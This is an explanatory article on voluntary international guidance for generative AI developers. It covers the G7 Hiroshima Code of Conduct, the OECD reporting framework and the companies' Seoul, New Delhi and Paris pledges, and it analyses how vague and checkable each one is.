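# International guidance for developers of generative AI, and how firms adopt it

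## What international guidance for AI developers is and who issues it

International guidance for developers of generative AI consists of principles, codes of conduct and company pledges on how to build and release systems that produce text, images, software and other content. Governments and intergovernmental bodies have written most of it since 2023, and almost all of it is voluntary. The central text is the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, or Hiroshima Code, which the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies issued in October 2023. It sets out eleven actions for organisations that build "advanced AI systems", meaning the most advanced foundation models (large general models on which other products run) and generative AI systems. Since February 2025, the 38-country Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)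 has run the Hiroshima reporting framework, a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Code. Companies have also signed pledges at international meetings in Seoul, New Delhi and Paris.

The Hiroshima Code is not legally binding, so companies may not follow it. Much of the available evidence on whether companies follow such guidance comes from the companies themselves.

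### Soft law, and why governments chose it in 2023

Lawyers call this kind of guidance soft law, meaning rules or guidance that states or organisations agree on but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. *IntLawNER* (2026), a dataset for training software to recognise references to international law, classifies declarations, communiqués and codes of conduct as soft law, but its test is whether states concluded the text as a binding agreement. A document's title is a poor guide to its status, because a text called a "Declaration" can be a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not a treaty, though parts of it may reflect customary law.

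The weight of a recommendation also depends on who issues it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 181 recommendations, 55 from bodies with enforcement powers and 126 from bodies without them. Firms have more reason to follow a recommendation from a regulator that can act against them on other grounds than one from a summit. The G7's guidance belongs in the group without enforcement powers. Half of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany could rely on EU law, but in Japan and Switzerland the strongest instrument was some form of guidance or an unenacted bill.

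The G7 governments gave some of their reasons in the documents they issued. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders promised to review and update the Code so that it would stay "responsive to this rapidly evolving technology". They also wanted the Code in place quickly. The official text, in *Documents of Achievement* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, calls on organisations to follow the eleven actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and had a code by 30 October. The EU's AI Act, which binds companies directly, was proposed in 2021 and did not enter into force until August 2024 (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026).

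The United States also favored voluntary commitments. Its government had obtained them from leading AI companies, and its policy, quoted in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), was to encourage allies to support similar ones. Canada published a voluntary code for generative AI in the same year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) treats the EU as the clear exception to this pattern of voluntary measures. A voluntary text also spared seven governments the work of agreeing on a law, and the Code lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. These advantages may have mattered as much as any stated reason.

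Soft law is often defended as a way for governments to try out an arrangement before making it binding. However, *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), a study of the rules that govern Antarctica, found little sign of this progression. Of the 19 direct links it found between the different legal forms adopted there since 1995, 17 were bulk retirements of old texts, and none turned a non-binding arrangement into a binding one. The comparison is loose because Antarctica has no AI industry to regulate, and the study notes that one form may influence another less explicitly. For AI, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives remain voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

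### The issuers and their reach

The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025), and whichever country holds the yearly presidency organises its work. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* adds that its decisions are not binding but carry political weight because of the size of the economies behind them. The G7 therefore cannot compel its own members or companies to act, but it can address companies directly, as the Hiroshima Code does, and ask another organisation to track what they do. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, it asked the OECD to devise a way to monitor voluntary adoption, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

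The OECD has a permanent staff and its own legal instruments. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which express a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow them. The Council chose a Recommendation for AI, though even a Decision would have bound only governments. The OECD cannot require companies to take part in the reporting framework it runs.

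Countries that host AI summits cannot legislate for other countries, so they invite governments and companies to sign pledges and rely on publicity. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. The newest pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dates from 9 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. It is unusual for states and firms to sign the same document. *AI firms sign Macron’s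 Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the pledge has no means of enforcement.

United Nations bodies have the widest membership and the least direct contact with developers. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and Golpayegani and colleagues put its support at 193 countries. It is addressed to governments but also offers "ethical guidance" to companies. The General Assembly has contributed mainly by creating institutions, which cannot give orders to companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in August 2025, as the UN's Global Digital Compact had promised a year earlier.

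Two standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Adoption is voluntary, and a firm can pay an auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Standards organisations cannot give their standards legal force, but legislators can do so by citing a standard in a law, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes as incorporation by reference.

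The Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed it by March 2026, but Golpayegani and colleagues found that none had ratified it, so it was not binding on anyone at that date.

### The OECD AI Principles and the two business-conduct standards

The Hiroshima Code builds on an older text. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has 47 adherents, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025): the OECD's 38 members and nine partners. Its first half contains five principles:

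- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half contains five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and labour markets. The adherents are governments, but the Council also "calls on all AI actors", including anyone who deploys or operates AI, to apply the principles according to their roles.

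The OECD has revised its Principles twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. In May 2024 it added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm. The Hiroshima Code draws on the Principles, and both call for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions in nearly the same words. The Code is more specific about methods and names techniques such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A 2024 OECD review concluded that adherents were implementing the Principles, but the OECD was assessing its own instrument, and the review concerned governments.

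The Code also points companies to two general standards on business conduct that long predate generative AI. The first is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which apply to every business of any size and create no new obligations in international law. Under them, a company should adopt a human-rights policy approved at its most senior level and carry out due diligence, which means assessing its actual and potential harms, acting on the findings, tracking whether the response works and telling outsiders about it. Where the company has caused or contributed to harm, it should help put that right. The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies these principles to generative AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* describes the project's taxonomy of the technology's human-rights risks.

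The other standard is the OECD's *Updated Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023), first adopted in 1976. It covers more subjects, including the environment, corruption and consumer interests, and sets similar expectations for due diligence. Observance by companies is "voluntary and not legally enforceable", but governments make a binding commitment to promote the Guidelines and must set up National Contact Points, offices that act as a forum for issues arising under the Guidelines. OECD Watch, a civil-society network, stresses that people harmed by a company can therefore bring a complaint to a government-backed body. The Hiroshima Code has no equivalent grievance mechanism.

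In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies both the Guidelines and the AI Principles to companies that develop or use AI. Its six steps run from embedding responsible conduct in company policy to providing remedies. The OECD found that other AI risk-management frameworks deal less fully with remedies and with consulting the people affected.

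### Timeline and main instruments

The dates below for the Hiroshima Process come from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP is an advocacy group that wants the G7 to turn the voluntary principles into enforceable law.

- **May 2019:** The OECD adopts its AI Principles. In June the leaders of the G20, a larger group of major economies, welcome principles drawn from them.
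- **November 2021:** UNESCO adopts its Recommendation on AI ethics.
- **May 2023:** G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima Process.
- **October and November 2023:** The G7 issues the Hiroshima Code; two days later the Bletchley summit opens.
- **May 2024:** The OECD revises its Principles, companies sign the Seoul commitments, and Japan launches a Friends Group of countries that support the Hiroshima Process (66 countries and regions by March 2026).
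- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **February 2025:** The OECD opens the Hiroshima reporting framework. The first wave of reports appears in April.
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- **February 2026:** Companies make the New Delhi commitments, and the OECD issues its due diligence guidance.
- **May 2026:** The OECD launches version 2.0 of the reporting framework, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put a system to use).
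- **November 2026:** Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call.

| Instrument | Issuer and date | Addressee | Do companies sign by name? | What should companies publish? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | UN, 2011 | States and all businesses | No | A policy; formal reports where risks are severe | Only the company's own tracking |
| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | OECD governments, 1976; updated 2023 | Multinational companies | No | Regular information on conduct and risks | National Contact Points, if someone complains |
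| OECD AI Principles | OECD, 2019; revised 2023 and 2024 | Governments and "all AI actors" | No; governments adhere | Meaningful information about their systems | OECD reviews cover governments |
| Hiroshima Code | G7, October 2023 | Developers of advanced AI systems | Only through the reporting framework | Transparency reports on significant releases | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, 2023 | Any organisation that uses or builds AI | A certificate names the company | Nothing | Auditors, if the company seeks a certificate |
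| Seoul commitments | UK and South Korea, May 2024 | AI companies | Yes | A frontier safety framework | No official checker |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | OECD, February 2025; version 2.0 May 2026 | Developers and deployers | Yes | Answers to the whole questionnaire, yearly | Not the content of the answers |
| EU Code of Practice | EU, July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Yes | Some documents; others go to the regulator | The EU's AI Office, under the AI Act |
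| New Delhi commitments | India, February 2026 | AI companies | Yes | Aggregate findings on AI use | No official checker |
| Paris Call | Six governments, November 2026 | Governments and companies | Yes | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

### Three levels of adoption

When a company claims to have adopted a code, it can mean one of three things. Endorsement means the company has stated its support, paper adoption means it has written policies that match the code, and practice means it acts on those policies. Under the UN Guiding Principles, which make a similar distinction, companies should "know and show" that they respect human rights. They must track whether their policies work, because having policies is not enough.

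Official texts and lists of signatories are good evidence that organisations endorse guidance, but they are evidence of little else. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations, including the French developer Mistral AI, had pledged by May 2026 to complete a report under version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework. At the end of November, Mistral AI was not on the OECD's public list of submitted reports. It may still file one, but a count of pledges would already have included it.

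Companies' own reports can show that they have adopted guidance on paper, since anyone can read the policies the reports describe or link to. The reports are much weaker evidence that companies follow those policies in practice. The OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says it may remove an organisation from its list if the organisation's actions contradict its report. But OECD staff do not assess the substance of reports, so presumably someone else would have to notice the discrepancy first.

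Outside graders mostly read the same published documents. They can correct for a company rating itself too generously, and they can confirm that it kept a promise when the promised act is public, such as releasing a safety report with each new model. Interviews and surveys can reveal what happens inside a company, but the results depend on who agrees to talk and how frankly. Observation over time gives the closest view of what a company does, because it can reveal a missed deadline or a quietly rewritten policy, and tests of released models can show whether a promised safeguard works. Some actions stay hidden even then. For example, only someone with access to a developer's systems can tell how well it protects its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Evidence that a company does everything in the Hiroshima Code also doesn't show that the Code changed its behavior, because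 a law or a customer may require those actions, or the company may always have taken them.

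## What the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. A preamble of about a page and a half gives its purpose and some general limits. The eleven actions follow, each with a one-sentence heading and a few paragraphs of explanation. The G7 invited universities, civil society groups and public bodies, as well as companies, to endorse the Code. All of them should follow the actions "in line with a risk-based approach", which means taking more care where a system could do more harm.

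The companion Hiroshima Guiding Principles cover the Code's eleven points in less detail and add a twelfth on responsible use. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, divide the Code's actions by purpose into six on risk management and governance (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 11), two on dealings with outsiders (3 and 4) and three on ethics and society (8 to 10). They also note that the G7 gave only a tentative definition of "advanced AI systems". It set no cutoff based on computing power, dataset size or type of input, so a company with a mid-sized model has to decide for itself whether the Code applies to it.

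### Actions 1 to 4: testing, monitoring and disclosure

Action 1 is the longest. A company should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before release and for as long as the system is in use. To do this it would need its own testers and independent outside ones, a secure place for them to work, and tests at several points in development. It should also keep records of its datasets, processes and decisions, so that someone can later trace where a problem came from. The G7 listed seven kinds of risk for the tests to cover:

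- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including help for people who could not otherwise build them
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination, and breaches of privacy or other law
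- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

The Code does not prescribe specific tests for the risks it lists. For weapons, a company might measure whether untrained people get further with the model than with a search engine. For self-replication, it might check whether the model can copy itself to another computer, and for bias it might compare the model's answers about people who differ only in ethnicity or sex. *The Gender Code* (2025) notes that neither the Code nor the Guiding Principles mentions gender, and that the Code does not explicitly call for diverse teams of developers. The general wording on discrimination can cover harms to women, but a company would have to identify those harms itself.

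Under Action 2, a company should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and act on what it finds. The G7 suggests paying outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes, and keeping a record of reported incidents.

Under action 3, a company should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The G7 says the report should include, for example, details of the safety and human-rights evaluations, the system's capacities and significant limitations, an assessment of its effects on society, and the results of red-teaming. It should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the system's output. This action closely resembles an American pledge from three months earlier. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) quotes the White House's voluntary commitments, under which companies would publish reports on all significant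 new public releases, including tests for dangerous capabilities so far as they could responsibly disclose them. Action 3 has no explicit exception for dangerous details, only a general "as appropriate".

Action 4 covers the information a company shares with other developers, governments, civil society and academics, including evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. A company should also set up or join a body that develops shared safety standards and practices. Under the action's heading, organisations need only "work towards" responsible sharing, and they may protect their intellectual property.

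### Actions 5 to 7: policies, security and provenance

To meet action 5, a company would write and publish policies for governing AI and managing its risks, train its staff in them and update them regularly. These policies should include privacy policies that cover personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs.

Action 6 covers security, especially that of model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A company should therefore keep them in a secure environment, limit who has access, review its defences regularly and run a programme to detect threats from its own staff. That programme should match the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. This unusual benchmark is sensible for a firm that guards its secrets well, but it sets a lower standard for a careless one.

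Action 6 does not rule out publishing weights for anyone to download. The G7 wanted to reduce "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access, and a company that deliberately publishes its weights has sanctioned the release.

Action 7 asks for ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, which are hidden signals in an image, recording or text. Provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user, which is the closest the Code comes to a technical specification. Companies should also try to offer a tool for checking whether their system made a particular item. The Code suggests, less strongly, that they also use labels to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

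### Actions 8 to 11: research, social benefit, standards and data

Action 8 asks companies to put money and staff into research on safety, security and social risks, and into tools that reduce them. The subjects include protecting children and the environmental impact of AI. Action 9 asks companies to prioritize systems that address the world's greatest challenges, notably climate change, health and education, and to support digital literacy. The G7 didn't specify how much companies should do under either action, so a company could meet action 8 with a small research team and action 9 with a charitable project, regardless of what the rest of its business did.

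Action 10 encourages companies to help write international technical standards and, "where appropriate", to use them. The G7 particularly wanted standards for distinguishing AI-generated content from other content.

Action 11 covers training data, personal data and intellectual property. A company could meet it by checking its data for harmful biases, testing whether its model divulges confidential information and adding safeguards for copyrighted works. The action is short given how many disputes there have been over training data. It does not require companies to list the works a model was trained on, ask permission to use them or pay for them, although "transparency" is among the possible measures.

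### How firm the wording is, and what an outsider could check

The word "must" appears once in the Code, in a reminder that states must meet their obligations under human rights law. For companies, the strongest word is "should", even for complying with the law. The Code also uses the weaker phrases "endeavor to" and "are encouraged to", and it qualifies nearly every action with wording such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible".

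| Action | Firmest wording for companies | What softens it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing and mitigation | "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks | "as appropriate" | Only what the company or its outside testers publish |
| 2. Monitoring after release | "should" monitor and act | "as and when appropriate" | Whether a bounty or reporting channel exists |
| 3. Transparency reports | "should include publishing" a report | Only "significant" releases | Whether each release has a report, and what it covers |
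| 4. Information sharing | "should" share and collaborate | "work towards", "as appropriate" | Membership of a sharing body, but not what members share |
| 5. Governance policies | "are expected to establish and disclose" | "where feasible" | Whether the policies are public and up to date |
| 6. Security | "should also have in place" controls on weights | "appropriately secure" | Very little without access to the company |
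| 7. Provenance | "should include an identifier" | "where technically feasible" | Whether marks and a checking tool exist and work |
| 8. Safety research | "commit to" research and investment | No amount | Published research, but not its share of the budget |
| 9. Social benefit | "should prioritize" | No measure of priority | Individual projects |
| 10. Standards | "are encouraged to contribute" | "where appropriate" | Public membership of standards committees |
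| 11. Data and intellectual property | "are encouraged"; "should" comply with the law | "appropriate" measures | Whether a released model leaks personal data or copies works |

The G7 mostly used "commit", apparently the Code's strongest verb for companies, with weak acts. Under action 1, organisations commit to "devote attention" to the named risks. A company that discussed biological weapons at one meeting and dismissed them could say it had done so. The word is also odd because the Code has no place for companies to sign. According to RTTNews, the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to applying the Code, but *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* found at the end of 2024 that the companies behind the Seoul commitments had not explicitly endorsed the Code.

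Under Action 3, developers only "should" publish a report, but this is harder to ignore in practice because anyone can see when a major model comes out without one. Actions 5 and 7 are similar because an outsider can look for a policy on a company's website or run an image through its checking tool. These checks are shallow, though, since a published test result may be wrong or selective.

The safeguards that matter most in a disaster are much harder for outsiders to check. Only insiders and invited testers can tell whether a company tested its model properly for weapons risks (action 1) or whether a determined thief could steal the model's weights (action 6). Action 1 calls for independent external testing, but it lets the company choose the testers, how much they see and whether they may publish.

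### What the Code lacks

The Code has no risk thresholds, meaning levels of danger at which a company must take a specific action. Companies should test for offensive cyber capabilities, but the Code does not define which results are tolerable. The Seoul commitments addressed thresholds seven months later. Version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire also asks about systemic risks with indicative thresholds, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of how the world's largest companies report on AI risks. However, the questionnaire only collects information about what companies do, and the Code it is based on still has no thresholds.

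Companies should update their documents "regularly" and report incidents responsibly, but the G7 set no deadlines for either. The Code gives no one outside a company the right to inspect anything, though the G7 promised in the preamble to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms", which led to the questionnaire.

The largest gap is the lack of a general duty to halt. A company should mitigate the risks it finds, but none of the eleven actions covers what to do if mitigation fails. Action 3 comes close by describing red-teaming as a way to judge a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This implies that some systems are unfit and should stay in development, but doesn't specify which ones.

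One sentence in the preamble partly fills this gap. There, the G7 says it is "not acceptable" for organisations to build or release an advanced AI system in a way that helps terrorists, encourages crime, weakens democratic values, is "particularly harmful" to people or communities, or poses "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises this as a prohibition.

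That reading has some merit, because the sentence applies to development as well as deployment and has no "as appropriate" to weaken it. If a company has tried everything and its model still poses substantial risks to safety, releasing it would be unacceptable by the G7's own standard, so in principle the Code requires the company to stop.

In practice the duty would be very hard to invoke. The G7 did not define "substantial" or "particularly harmful", and each company decides whether its own model qualifies. A company that wants to release a model is unlikely to conclude that the model is unacceptable, and a critic who disagrees has no agreed measure to cite. The sentence is also not part of the eleven actions on which the OECD based its questionnaire. CAIDP evidently thought the duty was not enough, and in June 2025 it asked the G7 for clear red lines against AI that violates human rights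 and for an obligation to terminate systems that evade human control.

### An example: a model that finds software vulnerabilities

A company that releases a model for finding flaws in source code could help security teams fix their software, but it could also help criminals break in. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, Anthropic developed its Mythos model to find coding flaws for defenders, and cybersecurity experts worry that it could strengthen attacks on the systems it is meant to protect.

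Under action 1, the company should test the model's offensive abilities before release, in a secure environment, with outside testers as well as its own. It does not have to remove these abilities, which the G7 noted can have useful defensive applications and "might be appropriate to include in a system". It should reduce the risk until it is not "unreasonable", but two firms could do this differently and each say in good faith that it had followed action 1. One might test whether the model can find known flaws in old software, train it to refuse suspicious requests and then sell it to everyone. Another might hire outsiders to attempt a complete break-in on a simulated corporate network, find the result alarming and offer the model only to vetted security teams.

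Companies could differ just as much over monitoring. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for customers who scan software they do not own. If it publishes the weights instead, it cannot observe most users and has to rely on a bounty scheme and news reports. Action 2 allows for this because it calls only for monitoring that is "appropriate" to the level of risk. The Code's only basis for concluding that a company should not publish the weights of a dangerous model it cannot monitor is the preamble's sentence on unacceptable uses, which is itself uncertain.

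Action 3 calls for a transparency report with details of the evaluations and the results of red-teaming, but a full account of which flaws the model finds best would help attackers. A cautious company might publish a paragraph and send the rest to a government agency under action 4, while a more open one might publish everything so that defenders can prepare. They might also disagree on whether a report is due yet, for example if they differ on whether early access for a few dozen customers counts as a "significant release".

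Action 6 matters more than usual for this model, because anyone who stole it could use it to commit further thefts. Under Action 6, the company's security should suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". One firm may take that to mean restricting access to a dozen named employees and isolated machines, while another may decide that the access controls it uses for its other models are enough.

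Under action 5, each firm should publish a policy explaining how it decides such matters, which would at least let customers see the difference. Action 7 hardly applies, because the model mainly produces a list of flaws, not content that might deceive anyone.

The Code doesn't cover whom a company should tell when it uses its model to find flaws in other people's software, or how long it should wait before publishing them. This may be the Code's most urgent gap, and the company will probably face it before the model is even released. Action 2 deals with weaknesses in the company's own AI system, and action 4 with information about AI risks, but neither was written with other people's software in mind. A conscientious company would instead follow the security industry's customs on disclosure.

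The Code also did not settle who could use advanced models. According to a June 2026 techpartner.news report, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, which led the G7 leaders to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme.

### A living document that has not changed

The G7 called the Code a "living document" and promised to review and update it "as necessary". The G7's digital ministers repeated the intention in a December 2023 statement, published with the rest of the Hiroshima package. Neither text sets a date for a review or says who would carry it out.

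There is no sign that the Code has been revised. In August 2026 the European Commission's web page for the Code, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), still offered the version of 30 October 2023. G7 ministers announced no change to the Code in their declarations of December 2025 and May 2026. In the first, they encouraged the OECD to help readers understand companies' reports (G7, 2025). In the second, they commended the revised questionnaire and said they planned talks on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare (G7, 2026). In March 2026 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), the wider circle of supporting countries, adopted an action plan that consists of workshops, training and studies of how the Code fits with other frameworks.

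The latest meeting of G7 digital ministers was held online on 20 October 2026. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the chair's statement took the Hiroshima Process as a foundation and raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate on frontier AI. Japan's minister said the Process should respond quickly to new risks. The statement named one such risk, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The closest the Code comes to this risk is its mention of models that copy themselves or train other models.

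"Version 2.0" therefore refers to the questionnaire, not the Code. The OECD updated its questions to keep pace with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, but the actions in the Code haven't changed since the G7 wrote them in 2023. Updating the questionnaire is easy because it doesn't require seven governments to reopen a text they have agreed on, but new questions about agents don't add expectations to the Code.

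Another clause helps explain why the governments may feel little need to revise the Code. It allows jurisdictions to "take their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. Without departing from the Code, the EU can put similar requirements into law, and Japan can write the principles into its guidelines for business, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa report that it did. A claim to follow the Code can therefore mean different things in the EU and Japan. Singapore and Japan are leading work to map the Code onto the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to the Friends Group.

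The other clause calls on organisations to follow the actions while governments develop fuller rules. This makes the Code a stopgap, but it has no end date and no provision for what happens when those rules arrive. Companies must obey any law a government passes regardless of the Code, and they have only the Code to follow where no law is passed.

### Is the vagueness a fault?

The best argument for vague wording is that it made agreement possible among G7 members that regulate AI very differently. When Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared their policies in 2024, the EU had a comprehensive law and Canada was drafting one, while Britain, Japan and the United States preferred lighter rules for particular sectors. The two researchers still found that the Code overlapped heavily with what each member was already doing, and they value it as "common guidance" that could bring national rules closer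 together. A Code with numerical limits might have had fewer supporters, and the numbers might have been out of date within a year.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can make claims that others can verify, describes codes of ethics or conduct as "far from sufficient" because they are abstract and nobody reliably enforces them. Even so, a code can be useful because a developer that adopts one concedes that it can fairly be judged by certain criteria. The report adds that concrete standards of behaviour can earn more trust than general principles, since claims to meet them are easier to prove false.

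The main difficulty with the Hiroshima Code is that hardly any conduct short of ignoring it altogether would clearly break it, so a claim to follow it conveys very little. The two firms in the example made opposite decisions about a dangerous model, and both complied. *Unmitigated?* finds the same weakness in reporting, because a company could submit a report on its risk management process without naming any of the AI risks it faces or what it does about them. The paper proposes that companies report against a fixed list of controls and the risks each one addresses. Such lists already exist. For example, the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has 72 subcategories of practices.

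Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the Code, but they conclude that its lack of specificity limits its practical use, and they set out what a "HCOC 2.0", a second edition of the Code, might contain:

- a glossary, with criteria for deciding which systems count as advanced
- a fuller list of typical risks, and categories of systems by potential harm, perhaps borrowed from the EU AI Act
- standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing information about incidents
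- certification of high-risk systems, and repeated audits
- ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress, possibly with a lighter burden of proof
- responsibilities for deployers and users as well as developers

Some of these proposals would be easier to agree on than others. A glossary and a report template would cost governments little and would help outsiders compare one company's red-teaming results with another's. Certification and redress would be harder, because someone has to pay the auditors and hear the complaints, and the Code would then begin to look like the law that some G7 members did not want. None of the proposals is an outright duty to halt, although requiring a certificate before release would come close.

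The questionnaire has since supplied part of this list, with a common format for companies and, in version 2.0, separate questions for deployers. But it covers an organisation's practices as a whole and invites an annual update, while action 3 calls for a report on each significant release. Those reports still have no common template, so the company with the vulnerability-finding model would have to design its own.

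## What companies promised at the Seoul, New Delhi and Paris meetings

Companies could not sign the G7's Hiroshima Code, which set no level of danger at which they should stop. They have since signed three other pledges. At Seoul in May 2024, they promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and to halt work on any model that exceeded them. At New Delhi in February 2026, they promised data on how people use AI and better testing in different languages. The Paris Call of November 2026 covers outside testing, incident alerts and ways to shut a model down. All three are soft law, so a company that breaks a pledge risks embarrassment but faces no penalty under the pledge itself.

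### Seoul: limits that each company sets for itself

Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, when the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. They consist of eight numbered promises under three outcomes.

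| Outcome | Commitment | What each company promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain the choice, and check whether a model has crossed them |
| | III | Explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
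| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Assign responsibilities and enough resources to keep the promises |
| 3. Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it is keeping them, except where that would raise risks or give away too much commercial information, and share further detail with governments as appropriate |
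| | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, if they do, in assessing its risks and its framework |

Commitments II and IV matter most. For example, the company from the previous section whose model finds flaws in software might decide that the risk is intolerable if an unskilled criminal could use the model to break into a well-defended corporate network. It would write down this threshold before testing. If tests showed that the model could do this, the company would add safeguards, such as refusals and checks on customers, and test again. If the risk was still above the threshold, the company could not release the model or keep developing it, a duty to halt that the Hiroshima Code does not impose.

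Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026) points out that the duty is only as strict as the threshold, which each company chooses for itself. Companies should consult "trusted actors" such as their home governments, but nobody has to approve the result. Each company also judges whether its own safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A firm that never wanted to halt could set its threshold so high, or describe it so loosely, that no model would clearly cross it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised existing frameworks for vague thresholds and safeguards that were not cautious enough, according to a summary in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, which evaluates AI models.

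Companies can also change their approach later if they publicly explain the change. Some flexibility is reasonable because the science of testing models is new, but a company could use that flexibility to relax a threshold just as a model approaches it.

Even when a company chooses its own threshold, outsiders can compare it with a model's published test results. If the company releases a model whose results exceed the threshold, anyone who reads both documents can see the problem. Outsiders cannot make a comparable check under the Hiroshima Code.

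Besides agreeing to the thresholds and the framework, which were new, the Seoul companies reaffirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and providing ways to identify AI-generated images and sound. These practices overlap heavily with the Hiroshima Code's actions.

The next day, governments signed a separate ministerial statement that frontier AI could pose severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States but not China, as signatories. The governments planned to work on shared thresholds, which would have solved the problem of companies setting their own. Stanciuc reported that two and a half years later, the Paris Call still contained no shared risk limits.

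### Who signed at Seoul and who published a framework

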